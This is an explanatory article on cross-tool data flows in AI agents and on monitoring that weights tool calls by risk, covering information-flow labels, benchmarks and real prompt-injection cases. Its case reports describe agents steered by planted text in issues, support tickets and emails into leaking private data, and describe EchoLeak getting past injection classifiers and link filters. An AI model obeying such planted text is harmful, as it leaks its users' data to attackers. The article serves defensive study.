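# Data flows between tools in AI agents, and monitoring that weights tool calls by risk

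## How agents with several tools carry data from one place to another

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Each action is a tool call, a request to run an outside function such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. Having several tools lets an agent do more, but it also lets data move between them in ways nobody planned, because whatever the agent reads through one tool can turn up in what it writes through another. For example, a password from a configuration file can end up in a report, or a sentence that a stranger put on a web page can determine who receives an email. Researchers and companies have published methods for identifying the tool calls where this does damage and checking them more strictly than the rest.

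An assistant might have three tools that are each ordinary on their own: one reads its user's private mailbox, one fetches public web pages, and one posts to a public code repository.

### The agent loop

The model never runs a tool itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle in five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools.
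2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model stops requesting tools.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the bug a customer reported this morning and open an issue about it in the repository. The model requests a mailbox search, and the application runs it and adds the text of the matching emails to the prompt. The model then requests a post to the repository and writes it from the prompt, which now contains the bug report, the customer's phone number, the rest of the thread and any other emails that matched.

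Earlier material stays in the prompt as an agent works. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, and later turns of the conversation still contain the messages and tool calls of earlier turns. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version meant to preserve the model's understanding of what has happened, so an email the agent has read can presumably still influence its actions after the exact wording is gone.

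The context (all the text the model receives with a request) therefore works as a shared store. Before the assistant was connected to them, the mailbox and the repository were separate, each with its own login and permissions. Now text from both sits in one prompt, and the model can use any of it in its next call. Ordinary access control does little to stop mail from reaching the repository, because it only checks whether the assistant may read the mailbox and whether it may post to the repository, and the user has granted both permissions. The copying happens when the model writes the arguments of its next call, so there is no line of code that copies mail into the repository.

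### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting an agent to many systems used to take custom work for each one. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP is an open standard with over 10,000 public servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits, according to *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

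An MCP server is a program, such as a mailbox connector, that offers tools or data. The AI application acts as the host and keeps a separate connection to each server. According to the official overview from Model Context Protocol (2026), the application combines the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model and returns each tool's result to the model as part of the conversation.

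One design principle in the Model Context Protocol architecture document is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The mailbox server therefore cannot query the repository server. But the host gathers the output of both into one context, and the model can carry text from one to the other. Some tools depend on this. In the protocol's specification for tools, a shopping-cart server returns a basket identifier, and the model has to copy it into later calls. The protocol handles the identifier as an ordinary string, first in a result and then in an argument. An access key that the model found in an email would travel the same way, and nothing in the message format would distinguish it from the basket identifier.

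### Sources, sinks and two directions of harm

A source is a place the agent reads from, which may hold private data, untrusted text or both. A sink is a place the agent writes or sends to, where leaked data or a manipulated action does harm. These are old terms in software security, and their use for agents varies slightly. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses "source" for an attacker's way of influencing the system, while Li and colleagues use it for the place where a secret is held. The definition given here covers both uses.

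A trust boundary separates systems or audiences that have different rights to see or change things. For example, one separates the mailbox, which only the user may read, from the repository, which anyone on the internet may read. A cross-source flow occurs when data or influence from a source crosses a trust boundary and reaches a sink.

Such a flow can leak secret data to people who should not have it, or bring in untrusted text that steers the agent's actions, even if no secret leaves. The steering usually comes from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to make it do something the user did not ask for. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker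 could work remotely by placing text where an application was likely to retrieve it. They argued that for such an application, processing retrieved text resembles running somebody else's code.

The weakness arises because trusted instructions and untrusted data share one model context, as lecture slides from UT Austin note. Developers can label text by its source, and Codex attaches a role to each item in its prompt to indicate how much weight the item should have. These labels influence the model but don't guarantee that it will follow them. Filtering incoming text is also difficult. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, using plausible business emails instead of crude commands, and that recognising them is about as hard as recognising a lie. This is a large part of why so many defences monitor the sink.

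The example assistant has two sources, the mailbox and the web. It also has two sinks, and the less obvious one is the web tool. Fetching a page sends a request to someone's server, and the address in that request can contain text from the mailbox.

| Path | Secret data flowing out | Untrusted text steering an action |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox to repository post | Harmful if the post includes mail the user did not mean to publish | Harmful if a stranger's email dictates the post |
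| Mailbox to web request | Harmful if the address carries private text to the site's owner | Harmful if a stranger's email picks the page and what goes into the address |
| Web page to repository post | No secret to lose, since the text is already public | Harmful if planted text dictates the post, such as a malicious link under the user's name |
| Web page to web request | No secret to lose | Mostly ordinary browsing, though it can lead to more planted text |

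None of these paths is always harmful. A user may well want the assistant to publish release notes that arrived by email, for example. Knowing the path narrows down where to look, but deciding whether a particular call does harm also requires knowing what the text is, who wrote it and what the user asked for.

The table suggests that reads and writes deserve different treatment. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) sorted the 69 distinct tools of a standard benchmark by hand and found 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or take external actions, and one that reads external data, the web fetch. He reasons that a read triggered by an attacker does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, so his auditing system lets the 44 local reads through unchecked but still audits the web fetch.

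### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known account of when these paths become dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June of that year, named three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any mechanism by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model;
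- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

He argued that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. In the example, a web page contains a planted instruction for the assistant to look up something in the mailbox and include it in a repository post, and the assistant has permission for each step.

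Willison advises people who mix their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. This is harder than it sounds, because one tool can supply more than one part of the trifecta. The mailbox contains both private data and untrusted text, since anyone can send the user an email. If the user removes the web tool from the example, mail still supplies the secrets and the planted text, and the repository can carry the data out. If the user removes the repository instead, web requests can carry the data out. Only disconnecting the mailbox breaks the combination, but reading mail may be the whole reason the user wanted an assistant.

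Rating tools one at a time makes little sense. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) give the example of an email search tool, which is neither safe nor dangerous on its own because its risk depends on the agent's other tools. They describe risk as a property of the session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also applies per session, and allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Willison's version concerns data theft, but Meta's includes "changing state" and so also covers an agent that is tricked by a planted message into deleting files or moving money.

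### Leaks without an attacker

Both rules assume an attacker, but Li and colleagues start from a case without one. A company asks its agent to migrate a project from one directory to another. The agent reads the configuration files, which contain production access keys, copies them to the new location and reports success. It has followed its instructions, but the keys now exist outside the boundary that protected them.

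Under their definition, the agent reads a secret and later writes the same value to a place on the other side of a trust boundary. Neither step does harm without the other. They count this as a safety failure of the agent only when the user wanted a summary, report or script and the agent included the credentials anyway. When the task required a verbatim copy, they treat it as a deployment risk that calls for controls in the surrounding infrastructure. The assistant that pastes a customer's whole email, including the phone number, into a public bug report is an example of a safety failure. Detecting planted instructions would not prevent it, because there are none. The MCP specification advises applications to show users the inputs of a tool call before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration".

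### Monitoring and its measures

Disconnecting tools limits what an agent can do, and asking the user to approve every call defeats much of the purpose of having one. Risk-weighted monitoring is a compromise that checks some tool calls more strictly than others, based on what they do and where their data comes from and goes. The term covers several published approaches whose mechanisms have little in common. Some label data for secrecy and trustworthiness and check the labels before each action. Others rely on tool annotations, which describe a tool as read-only, for example. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, Shavit has a model list the tools the user's request needs, and then checks every call except local reads against that list. *StepGuard* (2026) runs a separate guard model before tools execute.

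Tests of these methods often use four measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeds. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. None of these measures means much alone, since an agent that refuses every call has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

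Shavit reports false alarms both per call and per task, and the two rates can differ widely. If a monitor wrongly blocks 2% of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of tasks that take ten calls. If only one call in 10,000 is harmful, even a 1% false positive rate produces about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

### AgentDojo

Many published results rely on one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which was built to measure security and usefulness together. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes it as a standard framework in the field. AgentDojo simulates four working environments, each with its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals, called injection tasks.

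| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (bookings) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark creates its scenarios by pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment. In one workspace pair, the user asks how many appointments there are today, while the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code. The benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could realistically have put it, in content that the user's task leads the agent to read. Ordinary code then compares the state of the environment before and after the run to check, for example, whether the email was sent or money was moved. Debenedetti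 and colleagues chose code over a language model judge because a successful injection might fool the judge as well. Besides benign utility and attack success, they report utility under attack, the share of scenarios in which the agent finishes the user's task with no adversarial side effects.

In 17% of the scenarios, the tools that the user's task requires are also enough to carry out the attack. Restricting which tools are available cannot stop these attacks, so a defence has to check the arguments of tool calls or where the data came from.

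AgentDojo has limits that affect how any score should be interpreted. Its security checks test only whether the attacker's goals were met, so they miss accidental leaks on ordinary runs. In the 2024 version, each run is a single task with a fresh context, whereas people give real assistants one job after another. The benchmark has also grown, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations. The stock attacks are also dated. In the logged runs that Shavit used, one of them compromised GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in 300 of 629 scenarios (47.7%). When he ran a small live pilot with a current agent in 2026, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so a low success rate for the stock attacks may be due more to the model than to the monitor. The pilot is weak evidence that current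 agents are safe, because fixed attacks reveal little about how an agent would fare against an attacker who adapts. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to accept new attacks for that reason.

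## The theory of permitted and forbidden data flows

Computer security faced a version of the mailbox-and-repository problem long before agents existed. A military system could stop a user without clearance from opening a secret file, but it did little to keep a program with access to the file from copying its contents somewhere less protected. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) proposed controlling where information may go as well as who may open it. Information-flow control for agents still builds on this model by attaching labels to data and checking them before each action.

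### Denning's lattice

Every piece of information in the model belongs to a security class. A relation between classes defines which flows are permitted, where A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. A combining rule gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids.

Denning derived the other rules from the need for consistency. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to flow from A to C, since a program can already move it there in two steps. Data that combines A and B must belong to their least upper bound, or join, which is the least restrictive class into which both may flow. A less restrictive class would lift limits on one of the inputs, and a more restrictive one would block flows allowed for both. If the number of classes is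 finite and there is a lowest one, these rules produce a mathematical structure called a lattice. In a system that holds medical and financial records, for example, a letter that draws on both may go only to places with clearance for both.

It follows that a sequence of operations is secure if every operation in it is secure. A monitor can therefore check each tool call when the model requests it, without knowing what the agent will do next, as long as it keeps the labels up to date.

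### Labels for secrecy and trust

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to agents by giving each piece of data two labels.

The confidentiality label limits who may learn the data. The simplest version ranks public below secret, and data may flow from public to secret but not the reverse. A finer version lists the people who may read the data, and when two pieces of data are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

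The integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced the data. Here trusted sits below untrusted, which can look upside down, but the order ranks data by how restricted its use is, and an agent may do less with untrusted data. Anything that draws on both kinds is untrusted. With i for integrity, R for the set of readers and ⊔ for the join, the full rule is:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

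In an ordinary program, software can trace which inputs went into a value. Nobody can yet do this precisely for a language model, so Costa and colleagues by default give each output the join of the labels of everything in the model's context. In effect, the whole session has one label that each read can raise, so a single untrusted web page taints every later request the model makes.

### Two policies for tool calls

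Costa and colleagues define two policies on these labels. The names come from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*:

- Trusted action: a consequential call may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to make it or any argument that matters.
- Permitted flow: data may leave only if every recipient may read it, so the recipients must be a subset of R.

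If permitted flow is the only policy enforced, a prompt injection can still steer a call, but it cannot get data to anyone outside the reader set. Trusted action alone lets an agent send secrets to anyone as long as nothing untrusted has entered the session. Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for consequential calls, but accept either policy for tools that send data out.

Noninterference, the strictest standard in the field, requires that secrets have no effect on what outsiders can see. Few useful systems meet it, because releasing some private information is often part of their job. Such a deliberate release is called declassification, and the danger is that an attacker gains control of it. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic call declassification robust if an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than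 one who only watches. In their example, a program copies a secret into a public variable when a flag is true. The release is robust if attackers can neither set the flag, which would let them decide whether the release happens, nor overwrite the secret, which would let them decide what is released.

For an agent, this means that data can reach an unauthorised reader only from a session free of untrusted influence. Costa and colleagues assume that such a release is intentional. This is reasonable when the user asked for the release, but it does not cover the accidental leaks that Li and colleagues describe. An agent may copy access keys from the company's own configuration files into a report while working in a fully trusted session, and the trusted-action policy would then allow the report to be sent. Requiring both policies would stop the leak if some of the report's readers are not authorised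 to see the keys, but it would also block releases that the user wanted. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that robustness alone does not settle whether a release is secure.

### A worked example

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to read an email from her colleague Ben about a delayed product, look up the supplier's notice on the web and write a summary. Her company treats authenticated mail from colleagues as trusted. Anyone may read the web page, but outsiders wrote it.

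| Step | Label of the new data | Session's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted, everyone | Trusted, everyone |
| Ben's email | Trusted, {Ana, Ben} | Trusted, {Ana, Ben} |
| Supplier's web page | Untrusted, everyone | Untrusted, {Ana, Ben} |

The assistant might send its summary to Ben or post it on a public page, and the answer depends on when it does so.

| Call | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If either suffices | If both must hold |
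|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to Ben, before the web page | Pass | Pass | Allow | Allow |
| Public post, before the web page | Pass | Fail | Allow | Block |
| Summary to Ben, after the web page | Fail | Pass | Allow | Block |
| Public post, after the web page | Fail | Fail | Block | Block |

If satisfying either policy is enough, the assistant can send Ben the summary even after reading the web page. Planted text on the page could have put a false claim or a bad link in the summary, but no secret has reached an outsider. A company that worries about bad links can classify email as consequential and require trusted action.

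The order of the reads also matters, because the web tool is a sink as well as a source. Once the assistant has read Ben's email, a request for the page fails the permitted-flow policy, since the site's owner is not in {Ana, Ben}. If the assistant fetches the page first, the request passes both policies. The session ends with the same label in either order. If the email had come from a stranger, the session would have become untrusted as soon as the assistant read it, and the public post would then have failed both policies.

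### Labels that only tighten

Ana's session now stays untrusted. If she asks the assistant to pay a bill, the trusted-action policy blocks the payment even if the supplier's page was harmless. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its version of these rules, a session's label can only narrow, and that once the label blocks a release, no further reading clears the block.

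This is usually called label creep, and it is the main drawback of the approach. According to Kolluri and colleagues, strictly enforcing such policies reduces task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Full noninterference would reduce it further. Costa and colleagues say it would essentially mean forbidding any tool that may write to a public place after any tool that may read secrets.

Splitting work among several agents limits the spread of a secret label, because each agent has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated tasks of 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that introduced a secret label or ran under one. With four sensitive calls per task, sending messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with an ideal layout with direct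 connections. Adding agents reduced the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but more agents also meant more connections to monitor. Even the ideal layout could not prevent the label from spreading. The simulation used no language model and counted calls that a policy might block, so it does not show how many tasks would fail.

The remaining remedy is to make exceptions. In APPA, someone with the authority can approve one exact call, or a trusted program can redact the data before release. The agent can also read the risky material in a separate branch that returns only a restricted answer. Endorsement, the integrity counterpart of declassification, relabels untrusted data as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with ten to-do items, each of which needs a consequential call. The user can approve all ten calls individually or endorse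 the email once. Endorsing is quicker, but if the user has missed a planted instruction in the email, the labels no longer protect against it.

More precise tracking would reduce the need for exceptions. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually flowed into a tool call and drops the labels of the others. On an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, this removed 50% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. That may be a good trade, but it gives up the guarantee that no real flow is missed. FIDES (the system Costa and colleagues built) and CaMeL instead keep untrusted tool results out of the planning model's context.

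### Influence without copying

Information can also flow when nothing copies it. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts at a nonzero value. Anyone who sees b afterwards can tell whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. She called this an implicit flow, in contrast to an explicit flow, which transfers data directly.

Suppose Ana tells the assistant to post a stock warning only if Ben's email confirms the delay. Readers who know about this instruction can infer from the warning that Ben confirmed the delay, even if the warning contains no words from his email. Untrusted text can also influence an agent's actions without being copied. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a tracking system called NeuroTaint, describes how an email can act as a condition that changes which tool the agent runs, leaving no copied data to trace.

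A session-wide label catches part of this, because the warning carries the email's label whatever its wording. It has nothing to catch when the assistant stays silent, although the silence is just as informative. Denning discusses a short program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton that exploits the same gap. The program begins with two public variables, b and c, both false, and a secret a:

1. If a is false, set c to true. This marks c as secret.
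2. If c is false, set b to true.

If a is true, step 1 does nothing, c stays public, and step 2 makes b true. If a is false, c becomes true and b stays false. Either way, b ends up equal to the secret a but is still labeled public.

Costa and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy. For any given sequence of operations, changing the secret data cannot change what an observer sees, but the observer may still learn something by seeing which sequence took place. *SPA* (2026) goes further by checking the agent's plan as a program before it runs. Each step inside a branch or loop inherits the label of the data that the branch or loop depends on.

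### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Strict integrity labels forbid untrusted data from influencing an agent's actions, but users often want some of that influence. For example, an agent that pays an invoice has to take the amount from the invoice, which an outsider wrote. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) avoids writing an exception for each task by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor. The reference agent's model reads untrusted content as data but never follows instructions in it.

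The comparison with a reference was first applied to leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) counts a leak against an agent only if the reference could not have leaked the same information. Suppose a scheduling assistant has permission to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injection makes it send the calendar, the leak doesn't count, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information. The leak does count if the injection makes the assistant include a password reset code, which a genuine request would not have revealed.

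Relative integrity extends this to actions. Let T be the trusted inputs of a run, and TE the ordered list of its trusted inputs and effects, such as payments and messages. If two runs of the agent have the same T but different TE, something other than the trusted inputs changed what the agent did. The reference must then be able to produce each of those TE lists, though it may read different untrusted content to do so. Dongol illustrates the definition with four invoices, each of which the agent obeys:

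| What the invoice contains | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bill | Accept | The reference makes the same payment |
| An instruction to change the payee | Accept | The reference would pay the same person if the payee field named them |
| An instruction to make an extra payment | Reject | No invoice makes the reference pay twice |
| An instruction to delete the email afterwards | Reject | The reference never deletes anything in this task |

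The reference would also pay an attacker named in a forged invoice, so the weakness that allows the changed payee is in the plan, which pays whomever the invoice names. The trusted-action policy would block this payment, but it would also block every honest payment whose payee or amount comes from an outsider's invoice.

An agent can pass the tests for leaks and for actions and still be unsafe. Dongol describes a support desk where a language model decides whether a customer's email contains the right credential. A single injected email can obtain order details whatever the correct credential is, which no single email can do against the reference. The tests can miss this because the reference also reveals whether a guess is correct and sends order details to honest customers. Relative robustness rules out the attack by requiring the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the effects.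 Dongol proves that the support desk has this property exactly when the model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials, which can be ensured by comparing the credential in ordinary code. The weakness is realistic, since in recorded rounds of Tensor Trust, a game in which players guard accounts with prompts, a single 18-character input got past 43 defences that Dongol selected as examples.

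The main positive result is about a fence, a rule that takes tools away from the agent. If the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and keeps those tools revoked while the untrusted content is in the model's context, the agent has all three properties. This holds for every plan and every model behaviour the theory covers. The timing matters because an injection can act at any point after the agent reads it. The fence also blocks the plan's own later uses of those tools, so an agent with a fence on payments cannot pay a bill it has just read. A list of approved payees allows legitimate payments and blocks payments to strangers, but it does not block a second payment to an approved biller.

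Dongol also judged common defences on small model agents:

| Defence | No new leaks | No new actions | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke tools at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Revoke tools after reading the email and a secret | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Allow only listed arguments | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
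| Isolate untrusted text in a second model without tools | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| The same, with tags that stop answers computed from secrets | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| User approves the exact call | Holds | Holds | Holds |

A defence fails here if some possible model behaviour breaks it, even if real models rarely behave that way. For example, marking untrusted text fails because a worst-case model obeys the text anyway, although marking may help with real models. Approving a tool fails because an injected call can use up the approval the user meant for another call. Exact approval protects against an attacker who sees the messages, but an attacker who can also measure their timing may still learn something.

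The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the proofs, so the remaining doubt is about how well the formal model fits real agents. The theory requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. It does not cover agents whose language model chooses each call as it goes, as in the loop Anthropic describes, because they have no such plan to serve as the reference.

### What the proofs depend on

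A proof about labels can show that no forbidden flow of the kind it covers will occur if the labels are correct and the monitor checks every relevant action. The second condition, called complete mediation, is easy to miss. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A monitor that checks only the session's label before the call would find nothing secret, so APPA checks the label that the call would produce. Shell commands are even harder to check because a single command can read many files and contact many servers, so *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) monitors commands while they run.

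Security proofs also do not show whether the agent remains useful, since a monitor that denies every call is secure under the definition of leaks that Dongol uses.

A proof also does not show how often the labels are right. *PerMIT* (2026), which has machine-checked integrity proofs for agents' long-term memory, assumes that labels reflect the source of the data. If a language model does the verifying, the theorem does not establish that the model is accurate. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) describes current labels as costly and potentially inconsistent, and adds that applications cannot rely on MCP's optional tool annotations to supply them. APPA treats a tool without labels as unknown and blocks any call that depends on the missing label until a trusted process supplies it.

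Some evidence suggests that labelling tools is feasible. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), human annotators and OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, independently assigned five security attributes to 80 tools from a benchmark. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But both relied on descriptions of the tools, so a misleading description could lead them to agree on the wrong label. Labelling the data is a further problem, because the same email tool returns messages from colleagues and from strangers.

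## Case reports of leaks and hijacked agents

Researchers have found cross-source flows in many widely used products. Willison listed 17 reports between April 2023 and June 2025, covering ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Amazon Q and others. Most of the well-documented cases are demonstrations rather than thefts of data or credentials from victims who never agreed to a test. In a demonstration, researchers plant the text, act as the user and record what the agent does.

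One successful demonstration is enough to show that data could leak through a particular path in a real product on a certain date. We can learn very little from it about how common such leaks are. Researchers publish the attacks that worked, and many of them sell protection against such attacks. Accidental leaks are probably underrepresented because no one who discovers them has a reason to write them up. A vendor's fix for one path also doesn't show whether a general defence works.

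Five cases have detailed accounts from the people who found the flaw, the company that made the product, or both.

| Product | Source of influence | Private data | Sink | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server (2025) | Issue in a public repository | Contents of private repositories | Pull request in the public repository | None, researchers used demo accounts |
| Supabase's MCP server (2025) | Customer's support ticket | Private database table | The same support ticket | No reported customer leak |
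| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Email from outside the company | Anything in Copilot's context | Image address that the browser loads | None, according to Microsoft |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (2025) | Email | Personal details in the inbox | Web request from OpenAI's servers | None known, researchers ran a demonstration |
| Cline's issue-sorting agent (2026) | Public issue (presumed) | Credentials for publishing software | Unauthorised release of Cline | Unwanted software on some users' computers |

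### Pull requests and support tickets

GitHub hosts code in public and private repositories. Its official MCP server lets an agent read code and issues (bug reports and other requests) and create pull requests, which propose changes to a repository. Anyone with an account can file an issue in a public repository, so a stranger can write text that the owner's agent may read.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated how an agent could leak data from private GitHub repositories to a public one. The test used a public repository for a small game and several private ones containing personal information. The researchers planted instructions in a public issue, then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the instructions and copied material from the private repositories into a public pull request. The leak included the names of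 private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Both of Costa and colleagues' information-flow policies would have blocked the pull request, because a stranger's text had influenced it and it made private data public. Claude Desktop also asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs argues that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, which is plausible, but it gives no figure.

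According to the researchers, GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server, because the server's code had no flaw. They recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak, but it would also prevent an agent from copying a bug fix from one repository to another. Two months later, Invariant Labs (2025) previewed toxic flow analysis, which searches in advance for dangerous sequences among an agent's tools.

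In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote MCP server would scan the inputs of tool calls involving public repositories. If the scanner finds a secret such as an access token, it blocks the call by default, though the user can usually proceed anyway. The scan doesn't depend on where the text came from or whether anyone planted an instruction, so it can also catch an accidental leak of a key. GitHub warns that the feature does not stop leaks of non-secret data, so it would presumably have let the demonstrated leak of a salary through.

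That summer, a team at General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on a developer using Supabase, which provides databases for apps. Willison (2025) describes it in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A customer submits a support ticket containing planted instructions. When the developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets, the agent reads the instructions and follows them. It reads a private table and writes the contents into the ticket, where the customer can see them.

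The two sides disagreed about whether this bypassed row-level security, the database feature that controls which rows each user may see. General Analysis said that the agent's account bypassed it. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the protections remain fully enforced, but conceded that the MCP server had operated with higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true, because a database can apply its rules correctly and still show every row to an account that the rules exempt. The protection therefore depends on which account the agent uses.

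Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It had already introduced a read-only mode and settings that limit queries to one project or restrict which tools the model can use. Read-only mode would have blocked the demonstrated leak because the agent could not have written to the ticket. It would not help if the agent had another tool that could send the data out. Supabase still considers prompt injection its main concern in that mode.

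Supabase acknowledged that its defences had reduced the risk without eliminating it. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also experimented with using language models to detect dangerous content. Supabase now advises developers never to connect agents to production data and to use development databases or anonymised data instead. But it acknowledges that many people who build apps with AI have only a production database, so it also planned a "production mode" that would restrict risky behaviour when real customer data is involved, as well as access tokens with narrower permissions.

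### Leaks through web requests

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's email, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send an employee an email that it may later read. Researchers at Aim Labs found that such an email could make Copilot leak private data, a flaw they named EchoLeak.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that uses an email from an outsider. When an employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, its search retrieves the email along with internal material. Text planted in the email leads Copilot to include an image in its answer, with private data in the image's address. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and a Microsoft service passes the request on to the attacker's server. "Zero-click" means the employee never has to open the email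 or click a link.

The attack got past a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removes outside links and a list of sites from which the browser may load images. It could expose anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and retrieved files. Defences that check only tool calls would have trouble catching it, because Copilot made no tool call to send the data, which left when the browser displayed the answer. A monitor therefore has to treat the display as a sink too, at least if the display can load content from elsewhere.

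Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) found no exploitation outside research. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, so customers had little chance to protect themselves before the patch.

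OpenAI describes another email attack, this one on ChatGPT in 2025. The email looked like routine company business and directed the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to an outside website. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing with one user prompt, which asked for deep research on that day's emails about a new employee process.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, appears to describe the same attack. Its sample email and user prompt match OpenAI's, although OpenAI credits only "external security researchers". The attack targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research mode when it had access to the user's Gmail. In this mode, ChatGPT spends several minutes reading sources and writing a report. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests.

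Neither company says how many runs it made, so the gap is hard to interpret. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable version of the attack the day after its first report, and several variants of the email worked. OpenAI may have tested a different variant or used different test conditions. The researchers had refined the email over several rounds. In early rounds the agent refused, and in later ones it sometimes opened the website without including the personal data. An attacker's first attempt would probably have had a lower success rate than either company reported.

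Even 50% would be a high success rate for an attacker, who can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost. The chance that a given recipient loses data is lower, because the recipient must also have connected a mailbox to the agent and then make a request that leads the agent to read the email.

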